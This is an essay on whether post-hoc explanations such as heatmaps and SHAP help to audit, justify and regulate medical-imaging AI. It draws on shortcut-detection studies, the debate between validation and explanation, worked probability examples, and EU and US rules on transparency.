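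Then the team enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. The smallest enlargement raised the disc-only networks' AUROC to a perfect 1.0. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so these networks seemed to be using the wrong property of the disc. The networks trained on whole photographs might behave differently, since they never had a black border to measure. SHAP highlighted the disc in a whole photograph, which is where a doctor would look. So the second step of the critics' argument applies to auditors as well as clinicians.

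### What if the auditor suspects nothing?

The strongest evidence against explanation-based audits comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. When explanations are reported to have exposed a shortcut, it is often one the researchers already had in mind. Adebayo, who also led the study that scrambled networks' weights, examined whether explanations help when researchers don't know which shortcut to look for.

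The team deliberately built shortcuts into models. In one experiment, networks estimated a child's stage of development from hand radiographs, and the team pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. The team trained other networks on images with stripes or a blurred background. It also used knee radiographs and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, the team took images without it that the network had not assigned to the linked class $j$, and then added the shortcut:

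$$\text{spurious score}=P(\text{predicts } j \text{ with the shortcut}\mid \text{did not predict } j \text{ without it})$$

If adding the tag changed the network's prediction to "before puberty" for 90 of 100 images of older children, the score would be 0.90. The team counted a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. They then compared saliency maps by structural similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for tags on hand radiographs.

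| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Flawed and sound networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Flawed and sound networks' maps of a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the maps highlighted the tag when the flawed network used it, which is useful to auditors. In the last row, the maps of the sound network were moderately similar, and they tended to highlight the tag even though that network ignored it. An auditor who relied on the maps could therefore reject a good model. With the blurred background, all the saliency methods performed poorly, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

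The second row represents an auditor who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. A faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. For three of the methods the similarity is weak, which means the flawed network's maps looked different, but an auditor normally has no unflawed version of the network to compare them with. Retraining a network can also change its maps for reasons unrelated to any flaw.

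That last point limits what the row shows about real audits, because a shortcut the auditor doesn't know about can still be present in the images. The radiographs that DeGrave's team examined had laterality markers on them, so the maps could highlight the markers.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts and others didn't. Besides SmoothGrad, the team tried TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, and influence functions, which find the training images that mattered most to a prediction. These are the median ratings:

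| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, an improvement that still left people undecided. Even this improvement may not be meaningful, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model a point higher than the sound one.

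The study is good evidence that looking at explanations is a poor way to find a shortcut nobody suspects. It is weaker evidence against a full audit, because participants rated the model from what the researchers showed them and did not erase parts of the images or test the model on new data. In addition, the model classified dog breeds rather than disease.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies more directly, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. A measurable difference would show that the explanations contain a clue to the shortcut, but an auditor with only one model would still have to notice that clue.

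### Audits without a prior suspicion

Some methods can find a flawed model without anyone having to name the shortcut. One is testing the model at another hospital, although this misses shortcuts that work at both hospitals. Another is masking, which requires the auditor to know where the disease should appear but not to guess the flaw. The networks trained on PadChest failed the masking test before anyone had to suspect pacemakers.

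Counterfactual images, which a generative model alters until the classifier's output changes, are more informative because they can reveal what the shortcut is. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave and others made them for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from lesions that resemble it. Dermatologists who examined the altered images described differences in features they use themselves, such as the lesion's pigment pattern, but also in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

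A heatmap could hardly have shown a dependence on colour balance, because colour balance affects every pixel. Here the explanation was decisive in finding the flaw, but it was a different kind of explanation from the heatmaps clinicians usually see. Experts also had to recognize which changes made medical sense. A generative model may still change several features together, as the GAN did with lungs and markers, so the auditor has to test them separately.

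Newer image generators make those separate tests easier. Sourget and colleagues describe two methods. One, by Weng and others, automatically selects the area to change. In the other, by Pérez-García and others, the user marks what to edit and what to leave alone, and describes the change in words. An auditor could use the second method to remove a pacemaker without leaving a black square in its place.

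For shortcuts that are hard to see, auditors can test the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks certified to detect a single property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If a sharpness detector can separate the COVID-positive images in a collection from the negative ones, a model trained on that collection could use sharpness as a shortcut. Both sharpness and contrast separated the images in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This method finds the kind of flaw that saliency maps failed to reveal in Adebayo's experiments with blur, but someone has to choose which properties to test, so a collection that passes for sharpness and contrast could still contain other shortcuts.

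## Is proven accuracy enough to justify acting on an unexplained output?

A model can pass an audit and do well at several other hospitals even though nobody can explain why it flagged a particular patient. The clinician who receives that flag has good evidence about the model but doesn't know its reasons. Whether she may act on it is a question of justification, which is different from explanation. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, put it, an explanation describes how a reasoner arrived at a judgement, while a justification gives grounds for thinking that the judgement is a good one. (Joshua Hatherley is also an author of the 2026 defence of post-hoc explanations.)

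An output's explanation and its justification can exist separately. If an engineer proves that a network flagged a patient because of a monitor wire, the flag is fully explained but not justified. If a test kit has given the right answer for 990 of 1,000 similar patients, clinicians have good reason to believe its next result, even if nobody understands the chemistry.

Holm calls the two main positions the Validation View and the Explanation View. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output if the system has passed the usual safety and reliability tests for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she has a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced the output. The two views conflict whenever a validated model comes without an explanation. But both could be wrong, because validation may leave out something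 the clinician needs, and a post-hoc explanation such as a heatmap may not supply it.

### The comparison with aspirin and lithium

The best-known argument for the Validation View comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who in 2019 compared AI with drugs. London noted, as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount, that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* adds general anaesthesia and common antidepressants, but points out that doctors who use anaesthesia understand its risks and benefits.

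London also thinks the evidence that a treatment works is often firmer than the theory of why it works. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. A doctor who insists on an explanation can therefore choose a worse treatment because its explanation is convincing. Less accurate models miss diseases that more accurate ones would find, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

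*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) applies similar reasoning to prediction models, arguing that people find it hard not to read explanations as causal and so may trust or dismiss a model for the wrong reasons. It proposes basing trust on rigorous validation and on impact studies, which test how a model affects the decisions doctors and patients make together. In *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025), Carriero, de Hond and colleagues agree that many people who want an explanation want a causal one, which explanation methods often can't give.

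Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also base trust on reliability. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, say this approach requires developers to test a system on new data, compare it with its competitors and predecessors, and consult experts throughout the design. Durán and Jongsma object to adding an explainer because it is also opaque, so the problem moves from the model to the explainer.

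Treating a model's most influential features as causes can lead to bad decisions. Theunissen and Browning describe a much-discussed neural network that predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated these patients sooner and more intensively, but doctors thought it was a mistake. A list of the most influential features would have put asthma at the top without explaining why, since "intensive treatment" was not a single feature in the data. A doctor who read the list as a statement about causes might have discarded an accurate model or, much worse, sent patients with asthma home.

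An accuracy figure wouldn't have prevented that second mistake. The model accurately predicted who would die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without it. A validation study supports only the use it tested. London accepts this and wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which it has proved accurate.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while a study of a model's accuracy measures only how often its output matches the diagnosis. A better diagnosis doesn't help a patient whose doctor ignores it or has no treatment to offer. The counterpart of a drug trial is an impact study, which measures how using the model affects patients, and an accuracy figure is not a substitute for one.

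Aspirin is also the same in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on the scanner, the staff and the patients. Theunissen and Browning give the example of Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was trained on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs and was about 90% accurate. It was much less effective in clinics, where many photographs were blurred or badly lit. Sometimes it couldn't read the photographs at all, and it became a burden to the nurses.

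Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison for another reason. Medicine already expects users to understand some tools better than others. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because they can fail in ways the operator has to control. Cinà and colleagues add that not knowing how a drug works is a gap researchers should try to close, so it is a poor standard for new technology. Unlike a drug, a model can also give a diagnosis that conflicts with the doctor's. If it outputs "pneumonia" when she has concluded that the patient has heart failure, she has to decide which conclusion to accept.

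### A positive result that is right half the time

Suppose that a model flags 90% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity), and that 10% of patients have the disease. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Cleared | 10 | 810 | 820 |

A clinician can learn from the result without an explanation of it, even though half of the flags are wrong. A flag raises the chance of disease from 10% to 50%, and a clear result lowers it to about 1%.

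Whether 50% is enough depends on what she is considering. Let $p$ be the chance that the patient has the disease, $B$ the benefit of treating someone who has it, and $H$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. On average, treatment does more good than harm when $pB>(1-p)H$, which means when

$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}.$$

If the treatment is a course of antibiotics whose benefit is nine times its harm, the threshold for treating is 10%, so a flag that is right half the time justifies treatment. If it is an operation whose harm is three times its benefit, the threshold is 75%, so the same flag doesn't justify operating. Validation can therefore justify acting on an unexplained output even if it is wrong half the time.

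But the 50% applies only where one patient in ten has the disease. If the same model screened 1,000 people in a population where one in a hundred has it, it would flag 9 people with the disease and 99 without it. Only about 8% of its flags would be right, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The overall figures can also conceal differences between groups of patients. Suppose that 65 of the 1,000 patients in the study had scarred lungs, and that the model often mistakes scars for disease:

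| Flagged patients | Disease | No disease | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarred lungs | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Other lungs | 85 | 45 | 65% |
| All | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The 50% is correct for the study as a whole, but it is wrong for both groups. A clinician who used it for a patient with scarred lungs would overestimate the chance of disease fivefold. Reporting the groups separately would solve this problem without explaining any output. However, no study can report on every kind of patient, and there may be no figures for someone with only one lung.

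Doctors need accuracy figures even for a device whose workings they understand. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by passing light through a finger. Theunissen and Browning report that its makers had tested it in a mostly white population, and that a study published in late 2020 found that it often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Doctors who understood how the device worked could still have underestimated how ill those patients were.

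A disagreement between the clinician and the model raises a different difficulty. Suppose that before she sees the flag, she has examined the patient and put the chance of disease at 2%. Flags are nine times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it (90% compared with 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds by nine:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times 9\approx 0.18$$

Odds of 0.18 correspond to about a 16% chance of disease. But this calculation assumes that her reasons for doubt are unrelated to the model's mistakes. Suppose she doubts the flag because the shadow on today's radiograph was already there five years ago. If the model received only today's image, old shadows probably cause some of its false alarms, which would put the chance of disease below 16%. If it compared the two images, the flag deserves more weight.

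To resolve the disagreement, the clinician has to know what information the model received. The manufacturer can tell her that without producing a heatmap. A validation study could also help by recording how often the model was right when it disagreed with clinicians.

### Gaps in trials

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy". They think every medical model should be thoroughly evaluated, and that whether it also needs an explanation depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction in the background might not need one, but a tool that predicts complications might if doctors are supposed to assess the reasons for its predictions.

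They also argue that clinical trials are less dependable than defenders of validation suggest. Many trials include unrepresentative patients, soon go out of date or don't reflect ordinary practice. Trials are also slow and expensive, and most drugs that enter them fail. Cinà and colleagues are therefore wary of starting many trials of tools that nobody understands. Explanations could help developers discard a medically implausible model before its trial, or identify which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups.

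Both of these uses come before the model reaches a clinic, and most critics accept explanations at that stage. Trials have gaps, but it doesn't follow that an explanation can fill them at the bedside. If a trial left out patients with scarred lungs, the clinician doesn't know how often the model's flags are wrong in such patients, and she can't learn that rate from a heatmap of one scarred lung.

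### Should hospitals accept a less accurate model that people can read?

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard share many of the critics' doubts about post-hoc explanations, but they don't put accuracy first. They argue that a less accurate but interpretable model may sometimes be better for patients, because the benefit also depends on how doctors respond to the model. Suppose a black box would correct 10 wrong diagnoses in 1,000 patients and an interpretable model would correct 8. If doctors accept half of the black box's corrections and three-quarters of the interpretable model's, patients get 5 corrections from the black box and 6 from the interpretable model.

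As evidence that doctors might respond this way, they cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This tendency is more common when the algorithm seems opaque. They also cite a study by Cai and others in which some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge, and did not need it to be very accurate.

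However, clinicians in several experiments followed wrong outputs too readily, with or without explanations, so making them more willing to accept a model's advice could also do harm. The public may have other priorities. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard mention a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. Hatherley and colleagues are right that the more accurate model isn't automatically the better choice, but only a trial comparing the two models' effects on patients could show which is better.

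A readable model has a clearer advantage when the patient is unusual. Say a patient has a CURB-65 score of 3, with one point for raised blood urea. A doctor who knows that kidney disease has kept his urea high for years can discount that point. Her corrected total of 2 isn't quite the score that researchers validated, so she is partly relying on her own judgement, but she can't make a similar correction to a black box's pneumonia score of 0.87. Rudin thinks readable models are commonly as accurate as black boxes on structured data such as health records. Where they are, the hospital gets this advantage without losing accuracy.

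### What a post-hoc explanation could add

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation can help a clinician justify her own decision, partly by improving her functional understanding of the model. Their example of such understanding is being able to predict how a change in the input would change the output. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at these predictions.

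Suppose a model gives a patient a high risk of sepsis, and the clinician knows the score would be low without his fever. If a vaccination yesterday probably caused the fever, she has good reason to discount the score. But an explanation helps her only if it correctly predicts the model's behaviour, and several common methods did little better than guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on this. Software could check more directly by rerunning the model with a normal temperature.

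Hatherley and colleagues also think that post-hoc explanations become more useful when combined with what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which are accounts of how people designed, tested and deployed a system. They cover what the system is for, how clinicians took part in its design, what the developers did to avoid bias, and when someone will next check its accuracy. Theunissen and Browning borrow Helen Nissenbaum's comparison with consent forms for surgery. Patients who sign a form trust the training, certification and professional oversight behind it, and without that trust the form would not reassure them.

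An institutional explanation would provide much of what was missing in the worked case, such as who was in the study, how common the disease was and what information the model receives. It can also show when the evidence is out of date. Early in the pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives at the time. Eight months later, doctors knew much more about the disease, and both the virus and the people catching it had changed, so relying on the algorithm without an independent test was no longer acceptable.

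Most of an institutional explanation concerns how well the system works and for whom, and none of it explains a particular output. A defender of the Validation View could therefore accept nearly all of it. A heatmap does concern a particular output, but the heatmap measure that Chapagai and colleagues tested added almost no information to the model's confidence score. The defence is therefore stronger for institutional explanations than for heatmaps, which it sets out to defend.

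### Do critics hold machines to a higher standard than people?

Hatherley and colleagues accuse the critics of a double standard. Human experts also give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgements, and these explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence. Doctors rely on such explanations even when much is at stake. Abgrall and colleagues make a similar point about intensive care, where a doctor's decision to admit a patient may depend partly on intuition or implicit bias that the doctor can't explain.

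The comparison with human judgement is a good reply to the objection that an explanation is worthless if it doesn't reproduce the process behind a conclusion. A radiologist who reports pneumonia may not know what first made the image look abnormal to her, and if a colleague asks, she may come up with a reason afterwards. By the objection's standard, her explanation would be worthless too.

But the colleague can also ask whether she has seen the radiograph from five years ago, or why she doesn't think it is heart failure, and she can look again and change her mind. Her answers are useful even if she is mistaken about her own thinking, because they point him to things he can check, such as a blurred edge along the diaphragm. A heatmap can't answer follow-up questions, and although a language model can, its answers may be as plausible and as unfaithful as its first rationale.

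The radiologist is also responsible for her report, and may have to answer to the patient, her employer and her profession if she was careless. That gives her a reason to take care and to admit when she is unsure, though it doesn't make any particular report correct. Software can't take responsibility, so people have to. Holm assigns much of it to clinicians, who have to fit the output into a fuller picture of the patient, and he concludes that they need to understand the evidence they rely on. Theunissen and Browning want the institution that deploys a system to be responsible for its continued accuracy.

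A model is easier to trust than a radiologist in one respect, because a hospital can run it on thousands of old radiographs overnight and count its errors. Doing the same with a radiologist would be hard. A fair standard would account for both this advantage and the things a colleague can do that a heatmap can't.

### What is a patient owed?

Patients need reasons too, but they may not want the kind a heatmap gives. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions a patient might ask after an AI has contributed to a diagnosis. (This is Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm who named the two views.) The patient might ask why the doctor thinks he has the disease, what else the doctor considered, what the AI advised, why the doctor followed the advice, how good the AI is and who developed it. Most of these questions are not about how the model computed its output.

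Ploug and Holm use the philosopher John Passmore's idea that a good explanation supplies the particular knowledge the person asking lacks. A doctor who tells a man that decades of heavy smoking probably caused his lung cancer gives him a good explanation, even though she leaves out the mutations in his cells. A technically correct answer can teach the patient nothing if it addresses a question he didn't ask.

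They describe three concerns that might lie behind a patient's questions, one of which is certainty. The flagged patient in the worked case may want to know how sure the diagnosis is before he agrees to treatment. He needs to hear that about half of such flags are wrong, and why his doctor relied on this one anyway or decided not to, but a heatmap doesn't provide either piece of information.

Another patient may be surprised by his diagnosis, perhaps because he expected a different disease. His doctor then has to explain why he has one disease and not the other, which a doctor who has weighed both can usually do. Ploug and Holm argue that AI explanations often don't cover the rejected alternative. They wrongly describe most current methods, including LIME, as explaining a system in general, but their main point still holds, because a map of what raised the score for pneumonia doesn't show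 why the patient doesn't have heart failure.

Sune Holm argues that shared decisions between doctors and patients require explanations. He uses an example from Bjerring and Busch (2020), who think black-box medicine conflicts with such decisions. In their example, an AI recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed and lists the likely side effects, but her doctor can't tell her why this would be better than the alternatives. She does need that information, but a list of the features that influenced the model wouldn't provide it. She needs to know how patients like her have fared with each treatment, and then she has to weigh the results against what matters to her, which no model can do for her.

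Theunissen and Browning heard of a similar case from a friend of one of them. She had been through exhausting chemotherapy and had her cancer removed when her doctors told her that, according to a prediction system, another round of chemotherapy would make a recurrence much less likely. They couldn't tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it used or when it had last been evaluated. They pressed her to accept the treatment anyway. She was weighing how miserable it would be, and even a perfectly accurate prediction would not have settled whether the lower risk was worth the misery.

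The third concern is a patient's suspicion that the diagnosis is wrong or that commercial interests have influenced the software. Ploug and Holm argue that such a patient may need an effective way to contest the result rather than an explanation of it, and that this may sometimes include a right to a second opinion. To be independent, the second opinion should come from a doctor who hasn't seen the AI's score or heatmap.

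## What do regulators require, and would a heatmap meet them?

Patients who want to contest a result, and doctors who have to defend one, may expect the law to entitle them to an explanation. Whether it does depends partly on what lawmakers mean by transparency. Transparency about a system means information about the whole product, such as its purpose, training data, accuracy and known limits. An explanation of an output covers a single result, such as the score of 0.87 for the patient with a cough and a fever. Publishing a table of error rates makes a system more transparent without explaining any output. A heatmap is meant to explain one output, but it doesn't show how often the system is wrong.

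Most current rules in the European Union and the United States require information about the system, but none of the main ones requires a heatmap.

### What European manufacturers must tell hospitals

Many of the requirements in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that diagnostic software is usually high-risk because it is a medical device and device law requires an independent body to assess it. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves could be exempt from this classification.

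Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers the information about a system that the manufacturer must give the "deployer", the organization that uses it (here, the hospital). The instructions must include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health. "When appropriate", they must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data.

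One item on the list, which concerns individual outputs, requires the instructions to describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer would have to describe any heatmaps its product displays, but apparently has nothing to describe if the product has no such feature.

Article 13 also requires, more generally, that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explanation methods as one way to meet this requirement. Abgrall and colleagues think the Act ensures that users receive documentation but does not make such methods compulsory. The wording favours their reading. A hospital can interpret a score of 0.87 if it knows how often such a score turns out to be right, which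 a heatmap doesn't show.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what could help them, and a heatmap could count as one. But they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a heatmap made clinicians more likely to accept wrong outputs, it would help a manufacturer meet the requirement on interpretation but make the one on automation bias harder to meet.

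The duty to counter automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on manufacturers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a manufacturer can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many radiographs each radiologist must read per hour.

### When the European duties begin

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to begin in August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. It also set a new date of 2 December 2027 for the separate list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes some decisions about jobs, education and public services. Lawmakers delayed both dates because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess products weren't ready.

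The European Parliament wanted a much larger exemption, which would have moved all the product laws, including those for medical devices, to a part of the AI Act where few articles apply directly. In the end, only the machinery law moved, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Manufacturers of diagnostic software will therefore have to comply with both the AI Act and device law, although the Commission can now limit AI Act duties that device law already covers to the same standard. A December 2025 proposal to revise the device laws would go further and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Articles 13 and 14 could therefore change for medical devices before taking effect.

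Some products will also be exempt for longer, because later units of a model lawfully put on the market before August 2028 needn't meet the new requirements until the model's design changes significantly. Manufacturers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030. But a private clinic could go on using a heatmap program released before August 2028 for years without the information that Article 13 requires, though device law would still apply to the program.

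### What a European patient can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organizations make about them based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

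However, the right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. Diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so a patient whose radiograph the hospital's software misread normally could not use this right. The two categories overlap in places, since Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public health care. A patient whom such a system ranked as less urgent might therefore be able to use Article 86.

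Even a patient with this right couldn't demand a heatmap. A good answer might be that a nurse put him in the less urgent group partly because of the software's low score, and that she also considered his pulse and how he described the pain. This would answer several of the questions patients are likely to have, without describing how the software calculated the score.

It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. The Omnibus didn't list it among the provisions it postponed, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The right in Article 86 depends on that classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

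An older right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this right takes precedence over Article 86, which applies only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated their credit too poor. The Court held that people in this position can ask for the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. A company can't just hand over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed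 the result. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the person's interests against the company's.

Suppose hospital software moves a patient to the end of the waiting list for a scan, and no member of staff reviews its decisions. By the Court's standard, it would be useful to tell him that he would have been in the urgent group if his referral had mentioned weight loss. A list of SHAP values is a poor substitute, because SHAP doesn't reliably show how such changes would affect the decision. A heatmap doesn't show this either. The hospital could find out by adding weight loss to the referral and running the software again.

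When a doctor reads a radiograph and makes the diagnosis, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. However, in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. A hospital whose doctors accept nearly every flag without looking at the image might be in a similar position. But the case was about loans, and it is uncertain how far the ruling extends to diagnoses.

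### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the rule that comes closest to requiring an explanation of an output is a condition for an exemption. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which means that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's guidance on this exemption, lists four criteria. The software must meet all of them:

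1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

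Software that analyses a radiograph for pneumonia fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however well it explains its output. The FDA's examples of devices include software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. In another FDA example, a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft report, with a diagnosis for her to review, can avoid the device requirements, but not if it also analyses the image to produce those findings.

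The criterion doesn't depend on how opaque the software is. Abgrall and colleagues mention the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts low blood pressure from the shape of a patient's arterial pressure wave, but whose output has no simple physiological explanation. Because the FDA counts a series of repeated measurements as a pattern, even a fully readable program that analysed the same wave would be a device.

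Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The FDA issued another version on 29 January, and its page *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the guidance as final. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how the FDA interprets the statute. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for software that offers only one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided that it meets the other criteria. This would include a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still oversee a program that predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

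According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a manufacturer should meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's intended use, inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limits in plain language. Most of this information is about the system, but the output should also come with context specific to the patient. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Urgency matters because a clinician with two minutes to act can't independently review much.

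A doctor using a CURB-65 calculator can review its result independently by checking each of the five points against the patient's record and looking up the studies behind the score. If a black box instead used sixty laboratory values to estimate the patient's pneumonia risk at 0.80, and a list of SHAP values attributed 0.30 of this to raised urea, she could check that the urea was raised, but not whether 0.30 was the right amount to attribute to it. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept such a list. The statute refers to the basis of the recommendation, and if the explanation were unfaithful, she would be reviewing something other than that basis.

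### Devices and health records in the United States

A manufacturer whose device falls outside the exemption doesn't necessarily have to supply explanations. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published voluntary joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Like Article 13 of the AI Act, the principles give priority to information about the system and include an account of how it reaches its results only if one exists.

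Another federal rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers of certified record software don't have to include such tools, but if they do, they must give users enough information to judge whether the tools are fair, valid, effective and safe. The required details, which the rule calls source attributes, had to be available by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, what it shouldn't be used for, which demographic data it uses, and what data the developers trained and tested it on, but it doesn't list an explanation of a particular patient's score.

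The government now wants to drop most of this. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would revise the requirement. ASTP/ONC, the agency in charge, says the rule would fully remove these AI "model cards". The agency published the proposal in December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. As of late August 2026, the rule was still a proposal and had not removed the requirement.

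According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. But model cards can be useful even if busy clinicians don't read them, because a hospital can consult a card before it buys or switches on a tool. If a card shows that the developers tested a sepsis model only on adults, which an explanation of one child's score would not show, the hospital can keep the model off the children's ward.

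### Could a misleading map satisfy the rules?

Defenders of explanations argue that people need them to use their other rights. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. BEUC, the European consumer organization, adds in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that people can't challenge a decision without knowing why an algorithm made it, and that the companies using such algorithms may escape scrutiny.

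This is a good argument for explaining decisions but a weaker one for heatmaps, because it depends on the explanation being true. If a law required only that every AI diagnosis come with a visual explanation, the network that responds to monitor wires would comply as easily as the one that responds to opacities, since their maps can look the same. Maps from Guided Backpropagation would also comply, even though the method failed one of the scrambling tests. A patient contesting a wrong diagnosis would then have to argue against an explanation that might have nothing to do with the error.

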